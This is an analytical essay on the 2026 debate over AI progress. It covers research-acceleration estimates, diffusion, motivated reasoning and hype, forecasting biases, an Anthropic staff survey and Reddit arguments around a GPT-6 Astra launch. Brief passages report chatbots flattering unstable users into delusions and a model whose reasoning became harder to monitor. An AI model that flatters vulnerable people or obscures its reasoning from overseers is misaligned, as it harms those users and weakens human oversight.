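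Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace of progress means AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

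Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if the computing power available for experiments stays fixed, the rate of discovery goes up with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

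Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees with her calculation. But the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. In May METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed. The staff's estimate therefore adds little support to Cotra's calculation, which doesn't depend on it.

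Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also considers progress several months ahead of AI 2027. He sees no clear bottleneck, but allows that one could appear or that the estimates could be wrong.

Cotra's own model shows where a bottleneck might come from. To make progress four times as fast as it originally was, better methods would have to arrive seven times as fast. That would take 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for the ideas getting harder. Companies can copy AI researchers but not human ones, so 49 times is not absurd. But the copies run on the same kind of chips that experiments need. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study which found that the biggest advances in training methods have historically depended on large increases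 in computing power. If that remains true, extra researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

Outsiders can't settle this from the assessment, and they might not be able to even if they saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Someone who already expected self-improvement can reasonably take the estimate as confirmation, while someone who didn't can point to the figure of 1.4 for all developers, or to the 1.1 at the bottom of the range, and barely change their mind.

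### The speed of diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace of change is set by *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday work, which requires organisations, laws and habits to change. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit.

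Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its maker's tests. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. After a few such experiences, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand long trials, and a better model doesn't shorten them. Developers also learn some things only when people use a product. Self-driving cars improved over many years because each stage of deployment revealed rare situations that nobody had thought to test.

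Enthusiasts reply that AI is software, so a new model can reach a billion people in a day, and that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help with its own adoption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. This growth is hard to reconcile with a very slow spread of AI products. It is weaker evidence about diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because a company can spend heavily on AI before it reorganises any of its work, as the first factory owners did with electric motors.

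The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, without waiting for customers, hospitals or regulators. Slow diffusion in the wider economy therefore doesn't refute AI 2027's account of what might happen inside a laboratory. Equally, very fast research inside a laboratory wouldn't shorten clinical trials or the time offices need to reorganise their work.

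They do conflict over what happens after that. In AI 2027, superintelligent systems plan new robot factories, and governments create special economic zones to remove the usual obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence by itself brings that kind of power, and they expect people and institutions to keep deciding how much AI may do. Nobody has yet built a system that could test this. On both views, test scores in 2026 will rise quickly while most workplaces change slowly. By Bayes' rule, evidence about equally likely on either view gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

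## Motivated reasoning and incentives on both sides

Enthusiasts and sceptics accuse each other of *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Sceptics point out that many enthusiasts own shares in the companies whose success they predict. Enthusiasts reply that many sceptics have careers or reputations that capable machines would damage.

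### Wanting a conclusion and needing a reason

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments on the subject and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Kunda's main claim is that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. The bias arises as they look for support for their case. A student who wants to think she will do well at university remembers her successes more easily than her failures, and may come up with a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She doesn't notice that other memories would support the opposite conclusion, so she keeps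 what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

Motivated reasoning about AI is easy because AI's abilities are so uneven. An investor can think of the Riemann proof, and an illustrator can think of the research papers that expert reviewers rejected, without either of them inventing anything or ignoring a fact they have been shown.

Kunda also describes several experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. This happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. The same expectation could also make people more easily swayed by irrelevant details.

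Critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs alone could explain the results of experiments on wishful thinking, an objection Kunda took seriously. Someone who dismisses a benchmark result because it threatens their job behaves just like someone who dismisses it because their prior beliefs make it implausible, and those beliefs may be reasonable. This makes it hard to prove motivated reasoning in any particular person.

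### Skin cream and gun control

People may also want a conclusion because their friends hold it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this *identity-protective cognition*. They argue that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so that person loses nothing by being wrong. But someone whose opinion offends their own group can lose trust, reputation and even work. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, although the results are bad for everyone. Kahan and colleagues predicted that people who are good with numbers would be *more* divided by politics than others, because they are better at finding reasons for their group's view.

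They tested this in 2013 on 1,111 American adults, whose skill with numbers they measured with a set of word problems. Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash got worse for 25% of those who used the cream and only 16% of those who didn't, but people who focus on the number 223 may conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same four numbers as counts of cities, grouped by whether they had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and whether crime had gone up or down. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes pleased liberals and sometimes conservatives.

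When the problem was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When it was about a gun ban, participants' answers depended on their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for the less numerate.

The result about numeracy became famous, but it has replicated poorly. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* describes an early replication attempt that found motivated reasoning in general but no extra effect among the numerate. Kahan objected, in emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that this study differed from his in sample size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology. Later work has made that defence harder to sustain. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists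 several more studies that did not find the effects, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and a 2023 study that tried to address the complaints about earlier replications. So there is no good basis for saying that clever people are especially prone to this bias, in arguments about AI or anything else.

Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work. For most people, the question of when AGI will arrive is probably more like that one than like questions about gun control. It may be different for an engineer at an AI company who thinks language models are a dead end, or for a member of an arts faculty who finds them impressive, because each would have to disagree openly with colleagues.

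### What the two camps might want to be true

Financial motives are the easiest to document. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The next day it began presenting its share offering to investors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion company whose factions include "IPO hopefuls", people looking forward to the share sale. Shareholders gain if investors expect AI to keep improving quickly. But investors can sue over false statements in the documents for a share offering, so a company has a strong reason to be accurate at least in those documents.

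Evidence that money changes anyone's *forecast* is much weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that shifting AGI dates "often reflect funding cycles" and competition between companies. The paper supports this with a list of predictions. Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, Altman wrote of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expected AGI to begin in 2030. But these are different people predicting different things. Showing that funding changes forecasts would require comparing one person's dates over time with that person's need for money. Legg's record counts against a link, because he gave his date in 2011, when DeepMind was a tiny start-up, and was still giving it in 2023, nine years after Google bought the company.

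Critics also say that talk of AGI helps companies recruit and gives status to people who predicted it early. Both claims are plausible, since a laboratory can hire more easily if applicants think they will be building the most important technology in history, and researchers whom colleagues once considered cranks now advise governments. But critics usually infer these motives from a person's position, without showing that the motives affected what the person believes.

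Some AI enthusiasts have publicly expressed hope for a longer life. Kurzweil co-wrote a 2004 book with the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Hassabis predicting that AGI could bring "much healthier and longer lifespans". But this hope can't explain the views of enthusiasts who expect AI to kill everyone, such as Yudkowsky. Any bias he has must come from something other than the comfort of his conclusion.

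Sceptics may have a profession to protect, and many people feel threatened by AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said Americans increasingly fear that AI will erode basic human abilities, and described a "night and day" gap between the public's outlook and the optimism of AI insiders. But fear can bias people's judgement either way. A translator afraid of losing work may take comfort in thinking that machines don't really understand language, or may follow every new release anxiously and overestimate it.

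Sceptics with a public following also have an audience to keep. The title of Newton's essay, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, implies that readers go to sceptics for reassurance. Subscribers to a newsletter that mocks AI may well leave if its writer becomes impressed by it. A writer who announces an AI breakthrough every week runs the same risk by becoming doubtful, so this incentive applies to both camps.

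People may also be motivated to defend their past public statements. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, Bender has been identified with "stochastic parrots" since 2021, and Kurzweil has defended the year 2045 since 2005. All three would find it embarrassing to retreat, but that doesn't establish that embarrassment is why they haven't. They may still think they are right, and Marcus did praise the Riemann proof, which a more defensive critic might have belittled.

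### Hype without a liar

Claims about a technology can go far beyond the evidence even if nobody is dishonest. Researchers in the *sociology of expectations* study how this happens by looking at how forecasts change what people do. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, described the basic mechanism in 1993. Engineers promise that a technology will be able to do something, and funders pay for the work. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the engineers have to deliver it and rival firms have to join in or risk falling behind. Nobody involved needs to be fully convinced. For example, an investor who doubts that AGI is near may still buy shares because they expect other investors to.

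Promises of this kind sometimes come true, partly because people act on them. Chipmakers planned their products around Moore's law for decades, and their suppliers prepared for the chips the law predicted. Showing that expectations drove investment in a technology therefore doesn't show that they were wrong.

Promoters can recover from a failed promise more easily when the promise was vague. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts technologies that could have many uses with a narrowly defined one such as insulin, where a failure is obvious and hard to recover from. If a general-purpose technology disappoints in one use, its promoters can move on to another. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the extreme case *deep hype*, a long-term pattern of overpromising in which people predict that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined time, so nobody can check the prediction now. Ordinary hype about a product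 fades when the product arrives, but deep hype can keep attracting money for decades because it is uncertain what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come and how it will make money.

On this account, existing products also make the promise of AGI more credible, because people take improvements in a chatbot as a sign that AGI is on course. Venture capitalists play a central part because they make their money from a few enormous successes, which gives them reason to encourage founders to promise more than they can yet do.

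This describes much of what company leaders have said, and it explains why an undefined "AGI era" is so convenient to announce. But it is a weak argument that AGI is far away. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that there is "no evidence that such transformation is achievable", which is the point in dispute, and analyses selected statements by AGI's promoters without comparing them with early promises about technologies that worked. The paper also places the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023, when the institute had published it in March. And some of the boldest forecasts of 2026 do not fit the definition. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so people will soon be able to see whether they were wrong.

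Critics can spread hype too. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel complained that many critics accept companies' inflated claims about the power of their products and then describe the horrors that would follow. He coined the word *criti-hype* for this kind of criticism. One of his targets was Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which he thought overstated technology companies' ability to control people's behaviour. If advertisers are much worse at manipulating people than they tell their clients, a book that warns of their power helps them sell their services.

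Sceptics now apply this charge to AI safety researchers, who warn that the companies' next product might end the world. A company can certainly use such warnings to its advantage. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, a company Altman co-founded that offers to verify people's identities in a world full of AI, and so sells a remedy for a problem that another of his businesses is creating.

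But Vinsel's charge of criti-hype holds only if a warning inflates the danger, and judging that requires knowing how capable the systems are. A critic who warned in 2024 that AI would soon find thousands of security holes would have sounded like company marketing but would have been right. Companies also don't always benefit from such warnings. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the companies' research, and Nolan reports that Anthropic, which built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

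### Testing whether forecasters hope to be saved

Accusations of wishful thinking are usually impossible to check, but one of them implies a prediction. If people forecast AI partly because they hope it will save them from death, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the *Maes–Garreau law* in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to Kelly, the two matched every time, but nobody kept the data.

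Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. From a database of predictions going back to 1950, they took the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that the law was false for their data.

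The 22% figure is not decisive, because some forecasts would fall in that range by chance. A better check is whether older people predict a shorter wait. If everyone placed AI at the end of their own life, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by about a year, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, in a later version of the same dataset.

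That is decent evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but it doesn't rule out others. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone's life, whereas uploading or a singularity might, so the law could still hold for predictions of those. It also suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Some prominent doomers have very short timelines, which suggests that any such link is weak, but a survey would be better evidence than a few famous cases.

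Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One explanation is that a date twenty years away suits researchers, because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that they may have retired before it passes. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, which would suggest that expertise added nothing.

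Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each prediction was made, but they had read it as recording whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the data by profession. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% placed it 10 to 25 years away and 8% more than 75 years away. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The samples are small, but people who work on AGI seem to expect it sooner than colleagues in neighbouring fields. It is unclear whether working on AGI makes people expect it sooner or whether people who already expect it sooner choose to work on it.

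### Why 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of the public

The same question arises with a much larger survey, in which Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public about the future of AI in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded, and 39% of US adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then do at least four-fifths of their current work.

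Some of the gap comes from how the survey was done. Park (2026) gives the details in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up for an online panel, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but did not have a "don't know" option. Sacher and colleagues left out the people who answered "don't know". If they had included them, the 39% would have been between 31% and 34% of everyone asked.

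Comparing the percentages of people who say yes can also exaggerate differences in belief. Someone who is 55% sure that AI will reach this level by 2030 and someone who is 95% sure would presumably both say yes. If most staff thought it slightly more likely than not, and most of the public thought it slightly less likely than not, this modest disagreement could produce a gap as large as the survey's.

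The explanation most flattering to Anthropic's staff is that they know more. They certainly use AI more intensively. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of the staff say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Park reports that Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to such differences in experience. They note that the two groups seem to have much the same theory of the labour market, since in both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

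Their own results also show that the two groups largely agree about what AI can do today. If staff were simply better informed about the technology, the groups would probably disagree about that too. Staff may instead have a better sense of how fast AI is improving, because they have watched several generations of models arrive in their own office, and some have used models the public has never seen. But seeing fast progress can also mislead people, as it misled researchers in the 1960s who had watched their first programs succeed.

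Selection almost certainly explains part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. People who think AI will soon transform science are much more likely to apply to the company than people who think it is a better autocomplete, and employees who lose faith can leave. This would produce a large difference even if employees learned nothing at the company and owned no shares in it. Researchers could estimate the size of the selection effect by asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again two years later.

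Interest may also help explain the staff's answers, which they gave three months before a roadshow from which many of them stood to gain. Yet over half expect a machine to be able to do most of their job, which is an unwelcome prospect for many employees, though perhaps not for those with enough shares. In his study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people most certain that the technology worked were those who were committed to it but did not build it. The builders knew about its problems and had more doubts. If Anthropic's sales staff turned out to be more confident than its researchers, loyalty or interest would be a better explanation than expertise.

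Another approach is to look at knowledgeable people who don't hold shares. *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier exercise in which a panel of outside experts gave an average 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. A reader has disputed whether that figure correctly represents the panel's answers. It also isn't directly comparable with the 91%, because the scenario requires far more than a single Nobel-level discovery, including AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Still, it suggests that expertise alone does not lead everyone to the outlook that prevails at Anthropic.

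There are also people with very short timelines and little money at stake. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, and Cotra, who works there, thinks AI is speeding up research dramatically. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. He could still be wrong about dates, but financial interest is a poor explanation for his timelines.

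Selection and knowledge together could plausibly account for most of the gap, and we can't tell from the survey how much self-interest adds. The staff's forecast is evidence to the extent that they know more, but if some of the gap exists because Anthropic hired people who already believed the forecast, then to that extent the forecasts of 1,334 employees are hardly stronger evidence than the reasons they had before they joined.

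### What an interest proves

Suppose a company announces that it has built AGI, and an observer had put the chance of this at 50%. The observer thinks the company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because the announcement would please investors. By Bayes' rule, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the observer's estimate to 60%. If the announcement came instead from a laboratory that had nothing to gain and would make it only 10% of the time if it were false, the odds would rise ninefold and the estimate would reach 90%.

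When a company profits from saying it has built AGI, its announcement is much weaker evidence that it has. But the profit motive doesn't make the claim less likely to be true than it was before the announcement. The announcement would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to announce AGI when it had not built it than when it had.

A speaker's interest in a claim is therefore a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. How much the interest matters then depends on what evidence is available. Anthropic had at least as much to gain from the Riemann proof as from METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its stake hardly matters for the proof, because anyone can run the checker, but matters more for the estimate, because outsiders can't see all the evidence behind it.

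People are also more credible when they speak against their own interest. Anthropic's admission that its count of code overstates the productivity gain deserves more trust than the count itself.

C. S. Lewis invented the name *Bulverism* in 1941 for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to hold such a silly opinion. The explanation may even be correct, but it comes too early, because nobody has yet shown that there is an error to explain. Enthusiasts do this when they put all scepticism down to fear of being replaced, and sceptics do it when they answer a measurement by asking who paid for it and stop there. (Asking who paid is perfectly sensible if it leads to a look at how the measurement was made.)

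Each side can also accuse the other of motivated reasoning. But owning shares doesn't refute someone's claim that AGI is near, nor does fear for their profession refute a claim that it is far away. Whether or not AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, some of the people who predicted the outcome correctly will have had something to gain from their answer.

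## How Reddit and other online communities harden or test the disagreement

Most people who argue about AI in public do so on internet forums, and their choice of forum affects what they read, who answers them and whether anyone remembers their predictions.

### Where people argue

Reddit hosts many of the largest forums. It consists of *subreddits*, each devoted to one topic and run by volunteer moderators. Members submit posts, others comment, and anyone with an account can vote posts and comments up or down, which affects how many people see them. In its policy, Reddit attributes each community's culture to the rules moderators enforce and, less directly, to users' votes.

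The main subreddit for enthusiasts is r/singularity, which dates from 2008. According to its description, members study the creation of superintelligence, predict it will happen soon, and want deliberate action to make it benefit humanity. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* gives it about 4.0 million members, while Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* gives 3.8 million. Both figures include people who joined years ago and never post.

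Some enthusiasts thought r/singularity had let in too many opponents of AI, so they set up r/accelerate as a pro-AI alternative. They had the same complaint about r/technology and r/Futurology, which cover AI among many other subjects. Sceptics have r/BetterOffline, the subreddit for Ed Zitron's podcast attacking the technology industry. Researchers and engineers discuss papers on r/MachineLearning. According to *ML Scaling Subreddit*, r/mlscaling covers only research that uses enormous models, datasets or computing power, and who will pay for it.

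LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are much smaller than r/singularity, but many AI safety researchers post on both. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and the Effective Altruism Forum is for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Readers of both can rate a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, so a good argument for an unpopular view has a better chance of staying visible. Hacker News, which belongs to the start-up investor Y Combinator, attracts programmers from both camps. People on X and Bluesky mostly follow other people rather than topics. AI companies' staff make many of their announcements on X, while critics such as Bender and Gebru post on Bluesky.

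### How a forum can harden opinions

No published study seems to have compared AGI timelines across subreddits, or shown that reading a subreddit changes anyone's timeline. The nearest evidence is about Brexit. *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 871,000 submissions to r/Brexit from 2015 to 2021 and found that a user's current position was the best predictor of their later position, followed by how far they were immersed in an echo chamber. It concludes that self-selection entrenched the forum's partisans and that contact with opponents did not soften them.

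They also report that nearly 40% of interactions were between like-minded users, which they take as a sign that echo chambers dominate. But about 60% were not, so r/Brexit's partisans had plenty of people to disagree with. People had also voted on Brexit and parties had split over it, so opinions about AI timelines may be easier to change.

Moderators can make a forum more uniform by removing people. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an anti-AI subreddit whose moderators announced in 2023 that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026, a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Notifier lists a group with 125 members that allows no "decels or neutrals" (a decel is someone who wants to slow AI down).

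But some bans probably improve the debate. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that r/accelerate's moderators had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. The moderators blamed chatbots for flattering unstable people. These users were hardly sceptics, and keeping them would have made the forum easier to ridicule.

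Zhang and colleagues also ran the largest study of hostility in online arguments about AI. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the subreddits exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and the other four are general AI forums, including r/singularity. After discarding deleted and very short posts, they had a language model label the rest as toxic or not and identify the target of each toxic post. They defined a toxic post as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make a reader leave the discussion.

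| Type of subreddit | Posts analysed | Toxic posts | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The large gap between the general forums and the rest is convincing. The differences among the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups are not statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that enthusiasts are ruder than sceptics. The model's labelling was good but imperfect. In a sample of 766 posts that people had also labelled, it identified 79% of the posts people called toxic, and people agreed with 73% of its toxic labels.

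By this definition, toxic posts drive people away, and their targets are the most likely to leave. Those departures would make a forum more united, although Zhang and colleagues did not track who left. They also analysed only posts, and much of the arguing on Reddit happens in the comments.

Many of the 21 subreddits are mainly about AI-generated art, where people argue over copying, consent and artists' incomes. Being "anti-AI" also differs from being a sceptic. The anti-AI group includes r/AIDangers, and people who fear AI often have high expectations of its abilities.

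News doesn't seem to make the argument nastier. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator, and people flooded the internet with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. More people joined the argument and posts in the 21 subreddits rose by 141%, but the toxic share stayed between about 28% and 32%.

People can also distort a debate without being rude, by sharing the silliest things their opponents say. One subreddit in the study, r/ShitAIBrosSay, exists to share such remarks by AI enthusiasts. Enthusiasts have favourite targets too, such as Zitron. After the Astra launch, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT 6 Astra too good* treated him as a joke, while giving Marcus some credit for admitting that AI demonstrations are impressive. Even if every quotation is genuine, readers get a poor idea of what the other side thinks because they rarely see its sensible remarks.

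Outside the forums devoted to this dispute, people mostly discuss whether AI works for them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) classified 31% of 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits as expressing trust in generative AI, 26% as expressing distrust and 41% as expressing neither. Personal experience was by far the most common reason given for either attitude, and very few posts cited discussions on social media. This suggests that forums may have limited influence, but people often don't notice, or don't mention, where they picked up an opinion.

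*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) reports a more negative result from 668,063 posts in 20 subreddits. Of the posts that named a single AI product or company, 38% were negative and 20% were positive. The two results are compatible, since someone can trust a product enough to use it every day and still complain whenever it changes. Posts about OpenAI became more negative between late 2022 and late 2025, while the share of posts about Anthropic that were positive rose from about 20% to 35%. OpenAI's users objected strongly when it replaced an older model with GPT-5, and their mood recovered around the release of GPT-5.1. Evidently people on Reddit change their minds about AI products when they can try them. They can't test a prediction of AGI in 2030 that way, so their complaints and praise reveal little about anyone's timeline.

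### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, every forum had the same material to argue about. Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI, covers r/singularity together with r/OpenAI, r/ChatGPT and similar forums. The busiest Astra post there, with about three times the activity of any other, was a picture of a table of benchmark scores without test conditions or margins of error. Most of the top comments only expressed astonishment, but one member explained what the score of about 97% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath meant, quoting a description of the weeks of research mathematicians had spent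 on each problem.

Members of these forums also questioned what they read. In the top comments under the Axios article, people asked where the model was, since most paying customers couldn't use it yet. Others pointed out that the article had too little technical detail for anyone to evaluate the talk of an AGI era.

The two camps met on Hacker News, where kibae's thread *GPT-6 Astra* drew 95 comments within about an hour. OpenAI had compared Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The user intenex objected that this was "extremely misleading" because Sol had not had the software that helped Astra and would have scored about 30% with it. An OpenAI employee had already acknowledged to another user that the comparison was not like for like, and had said the real improvement was closer to a rise from 30% to 99%.

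The complaint came from intenex, who was not a sceptic. intenex still thought the result was valid, was ready to call Astra AGI if the benchmarks were roughly accurate, and asked doubters what else a machine would have to do. One person answered that it had to pass the Turing test. Another dismissed the benchmarks as a case of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Forum members had corrected a number in public with the company's help, but people still disagreed about what the corrected number showed.

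Doubters in the thread paid more attention to OpenAI's promotional video. One noticed that it kept cutting away just before Astra finished a task, and that the tasks were simple ones, such as uploading photos and changing the background colour of a slide. This commenter reasoned that the claim of AGI was farcical if the company's own advertisement showed nothing better. This is not a strong argument, because companies usually advertise tasks that customers will recognise rather than the hardest ones their products can do.

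In the same thread, users responded differently to a result that contradicted expectations. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some users wondered how that could fit with OpenAI's other figures. Others concluded that the index was flawed, and one wrote that no benchmark deserved trust if it put Anthropic's Opus 5 above Fable 5. It can be reasonable to reject a test because of its result, as when a thermometer reads 30 degrees in a snowstorm, but people who do so whenever they dislike a score stop learning from tests.

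Sceptical bloggers focused on other issues. Quick Luddite Notes' *GPT-6 Astra and the AGI* quoted a reader who pointed out that OpenAI had used an explicit definition of AGI, including in its agreement with Microsoft. Monroe barely discussed what Astra could do. He wrote about shortages of fuel, plastic, helium and aluminium, which he traced to the American war on Iran, and about local resistance to data centres. He also reported a rise in online attacks on Bender, Gebru and other researchers, and wrote that companies had surely orchestrated some of them, but offered no evidence.

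Enthusiasts mostly relied on scores and on their experience with earlier models, while sceptics relied on the advertisement, the missing definition and the industry's physical limits. A model can score well even if helium is scarce, so the points about scores and helium don't refute each other. According to Latent Space, some safety researchers on X thought the argument over the label mattered less than OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

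### Yearly threads, reminder bots and old claims

Each New Year, r/singularity holds a thread in which members predict when AGI, superintelligence and the singularity will arrive. Members can also ask a reminder bot to message them after a chosen interval so that they can check whether a claim came true.

Users also bring back old forecasts without a bot. *r/singularity · Thursday, January 1, 2026* (2026), a machine-written digest, lists a post that revived a 2023 forecast by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. Karpathy had expected AGI to transform society while people went on debating whether it could really reason. Members liked the forecast, but as posted it had no date and no measure of "transform", so nothing that had happened by the start of 2026 could have counted against it.

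These habits are better than forgetting, but they favour successful guesses. Suppose 1,000 people each choose a year for AGI at random between 2025 and 2034. If AGI arrives in any of those years, about 100 people will have picked the right one, and they will have good reason to come back and say so. Readers will see 100 correct predictions, though all of them were random guesses. Separating skill from luck would require scoring all 1,000 forecasts, including those from people who have left the forum. Nobody seems to have published such scores for r/singularity's threads.

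Some smaller forums ask for more precise predictions. *2026 prediction thread* (2025), on a forum called The Motte, asked members to state how confident they were in each prediction, and told anyone who called a prediction wrong to supply their own odds. One item was whether Yudkowsky would declare by the end of 2026 that AGI or superintelligence had arrived. That prediction can be scored without an agreed definition of either term, but the result would record Yudkowsky's judgement rather than measure what machines can do.

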